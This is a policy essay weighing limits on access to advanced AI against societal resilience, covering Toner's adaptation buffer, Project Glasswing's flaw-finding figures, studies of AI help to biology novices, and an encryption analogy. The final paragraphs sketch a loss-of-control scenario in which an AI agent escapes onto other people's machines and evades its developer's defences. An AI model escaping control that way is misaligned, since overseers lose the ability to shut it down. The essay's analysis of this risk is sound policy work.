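In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If limits on access keep a capability from nine in ten would-be attackers, and defences stop nine in ten of the rest, one attacker in a hundred succeeds. If the model's weights then leak, one in ten succeeds. If society had relied on the limits alone, a leak would let every attacker succeed.

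To support their warning that limits will keep tightening, Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the public has sometimes accepted wider government powers, as when dynamite bombings led to more surveillance.

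Kapoor and Narayanan would instead strengthen the systems that a model could be used to attack. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and distributed fixes faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to get similar help, including AI-assisted searches for their weaknesses.

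They regard a government intervention as more "extraordinary" the more of these three marks it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, without evidence that the harm has happened.
- It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

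A measure with one of these marks may still be justified, but each additional mark raises the standard it has to meet. The American order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June had all three to some degree. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the order came less than two weeks after the White House set up a voluntary review process, and that officials lifted it at the end of the month.

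Mandatory screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan support, has the first two marks. It guards against an attack that nobody is known to have carried out, and it burdens suppliers and researchers who have done nothing wrong. The marks are therefore useful for comparing particular measures, but they don't separate resilience from restriction.

Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is bad at all this. They think that is partly why orders to a few AI companies look so attractive. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. But hospitals may face AI-assisted attacks well before policymaking improves.

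### Where defences can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on access work at the first two stages. The paper calls the other measures adaptation. They reduce the damage a capability does without limiting its spread.

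The table applies their three kinds of adaptation to two threats. The power grid examples are theirs, and the pathogen examples draw on other proposals in this debate.

| Kind of measure | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, which makes dangerous use harder or riskier | International cooperation to prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence, which stops the use from causing harm | AI tools that find and repair flaws | Protective equipment and vaccines |
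| Remedy, which limits the damage afterwards | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Rapid production of treatments |

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation should complement limits on access rather than replace them, just as countries both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that still occurs. They define resilience as the ability to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses worked. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, only months may pass between the first model with a dangerous skill and the first such model that anybody can download.

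### The adaptation buffer

Toner treats those months as time to prepare. She agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that advanced AI could help terrorists do enormous damage, but disagrees that governments can keep it from them indefinitely. Her "adaptation buffer" is the period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner suggests that governments could use the buffer to prepare for cyberattacks by training the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them change their security practices. Security companies could build the newest models' skills into widely used products before attackers had equivalent models. Officials could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include DNA screening, antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can increase production quickly, stores of protective equipment, and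 better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide access, and Toner supports keeping the newest models private for this reason. The other is to recognise a capability sooner. If developers could forecast a skill six months before any model had it, and open models followed five months after the first closed one, defenders would have eleven months instead of five. A forecast doesn't deprive anyone of a useful model. It may be wrong, but some of the preparation would still be useful, since better disease monitoring also helps against natural outbreaks.

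Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. She also admits that this buffer may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing has tested part of this idea by giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use anything similar. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

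Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in such software by 2 November. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of these to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about one in eight of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some may be wrong. The fixes reduce the danger only for users who have installed them.

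Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had already complained in May that few flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic had published little detail (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

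VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is more convincing. It says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic itself says that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. A model can find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so defenders also need money and staff for repairs.

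VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if the programme had succeeded and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so the figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

A head start has to cover several steps. Suppose defenders get a capable model L days before attackers do. They need f days to find a flaw, v to verify and report it, w to write a fix and i to install it. They finish in time if

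f + v + w + i < L

By Anthropic's figures from May, a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. If the other steps took 30, 60 and 45 days, the total would be 149 days, just within a five-month lead. A hospital that took 180 days to install the fix, instead of 45, would need 284 days in total, which is more than four months longer than the lead.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's October experiment with an open-weight model confirmed. Once a fix is public, protection depends mostly on how quickly users install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, often because they have to test an update first or shut a system down to install it.

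Glasswing also shows how narrow early access can be. It began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations. The company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The partners were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need access, although they included makers of software that many of the others use.

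Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of attack skills. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about many companies, but it ended much of the head start for defenders who were still waiting for access.

The limits can also hinder defenders during an attack, as Hugging Face found when commercial models blocked its investigation of the July break-in. InfoQ (2026) adds that the company kept sensitive records in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. The case is good evidence for giving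 investigators access quickly, which developers could do by approving hospitals and security teams before an emergency.

### How much AI helps novices with biology

The resilience case for biology relies partly on the practical skill that an attacker still needs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

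Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI made no detectable difference on this measure, but there were too few successes to rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

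AI helped novices much more with work they could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert results. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

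Together, the studies suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle with the models of mid-2025. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on the later steps of an attack. It also complicates Toner's earlier judgement that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly in sight. But the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A partly trained biologist might also benefit more than a novice, because someone with the manual skills may mainly lack knowledge that a model can supply.

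### Is encryption a better comparison?

Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a technology that governments tried to restrict but were better off releasing. The United States limited exports of encryption software and proposed backdoors that would let officials read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

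Encryption software is in one respect a closer match for AI than uranium is, because it is information that people can copy, as they can copy model weights. Its history supports the prediction that export controls on a published file will fail.

But encryption was safe to release because it strongly favours the person defending a secret. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds hardly any work for the user. A computer that tests a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, and about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. Criminals also use encryption to hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but on the whole its spread made computers and communications safer.

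A model that finds software flaws can favour either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first and how quickly defenders can install a fix. A model with expert skill in making pathogens might favour attackers even if everyone had it, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than an infection takes to spread. The failure of encryption controls is therefore evidence that people will get around limits on AI, but not that the results will be harmless.

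### Matching the response to the hazard

Defenders have the best chance of keeping pace with attackers in software that its maker still maintains and can update automatically, such as browsers, phones and cloud services. Even Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that frequently updated software is more resilient. Here, giving defenders access a few weeks or months early may be enough, and wide access afterwards helps them find the remaining flaws.

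Attackers keep an advantage against power stations, water plants and hospitals that can't easily update their systems. Better models for defenders help less there, because operators can't easily fix the flaws they find. Operators can disconnect vital controls from the internet, keep manual alternatives and store spare parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a damaged transformer can take years to replace, so these preparations have to start long before an attack. Limits on access are more valuable here than for browsers, but operators still have to use the time those limits give them to prepare.

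Defenders have several chances to stop a pathogen attack before an outbreak, but they are at a disadvantage once a contagious agent has spread. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that software companies may have needed only a few weeks' lead to prepare for Mythos, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and surveillance take far longer to prepare. They also warn that a government without such defences may see a sudden crackdown as its only option.

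The case for restricting access is therefore strongest in narrow areas of biology. A ban on publishing the weights of expert-level virology models would sacrifice fewer benefits than a ban on all capable open models, especially if developers could remove those skills or if vetted researchers could use them through a closed service. The ban would work only if every country with leading developers joined, and it could not protect anyone from models already public. Governments would still need to screen DNA orders and prepare for outbreaks.

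Toner's argument does not cover loss of control. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to one gradual form of loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes work, require human approval for certain decisions and remove an AI system that had done harm.

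Those measures assume that somebody can still switch the system off. If an AI agent has escaped onto other people's machines, ordinary security might slow its spread, but a sufficiently capable agent might get around those defences as it got around its developer's. The best opportunity to stop such an agent comes while the model is still in training or testing, and a policy that responds only after the capability has spread would miss it.
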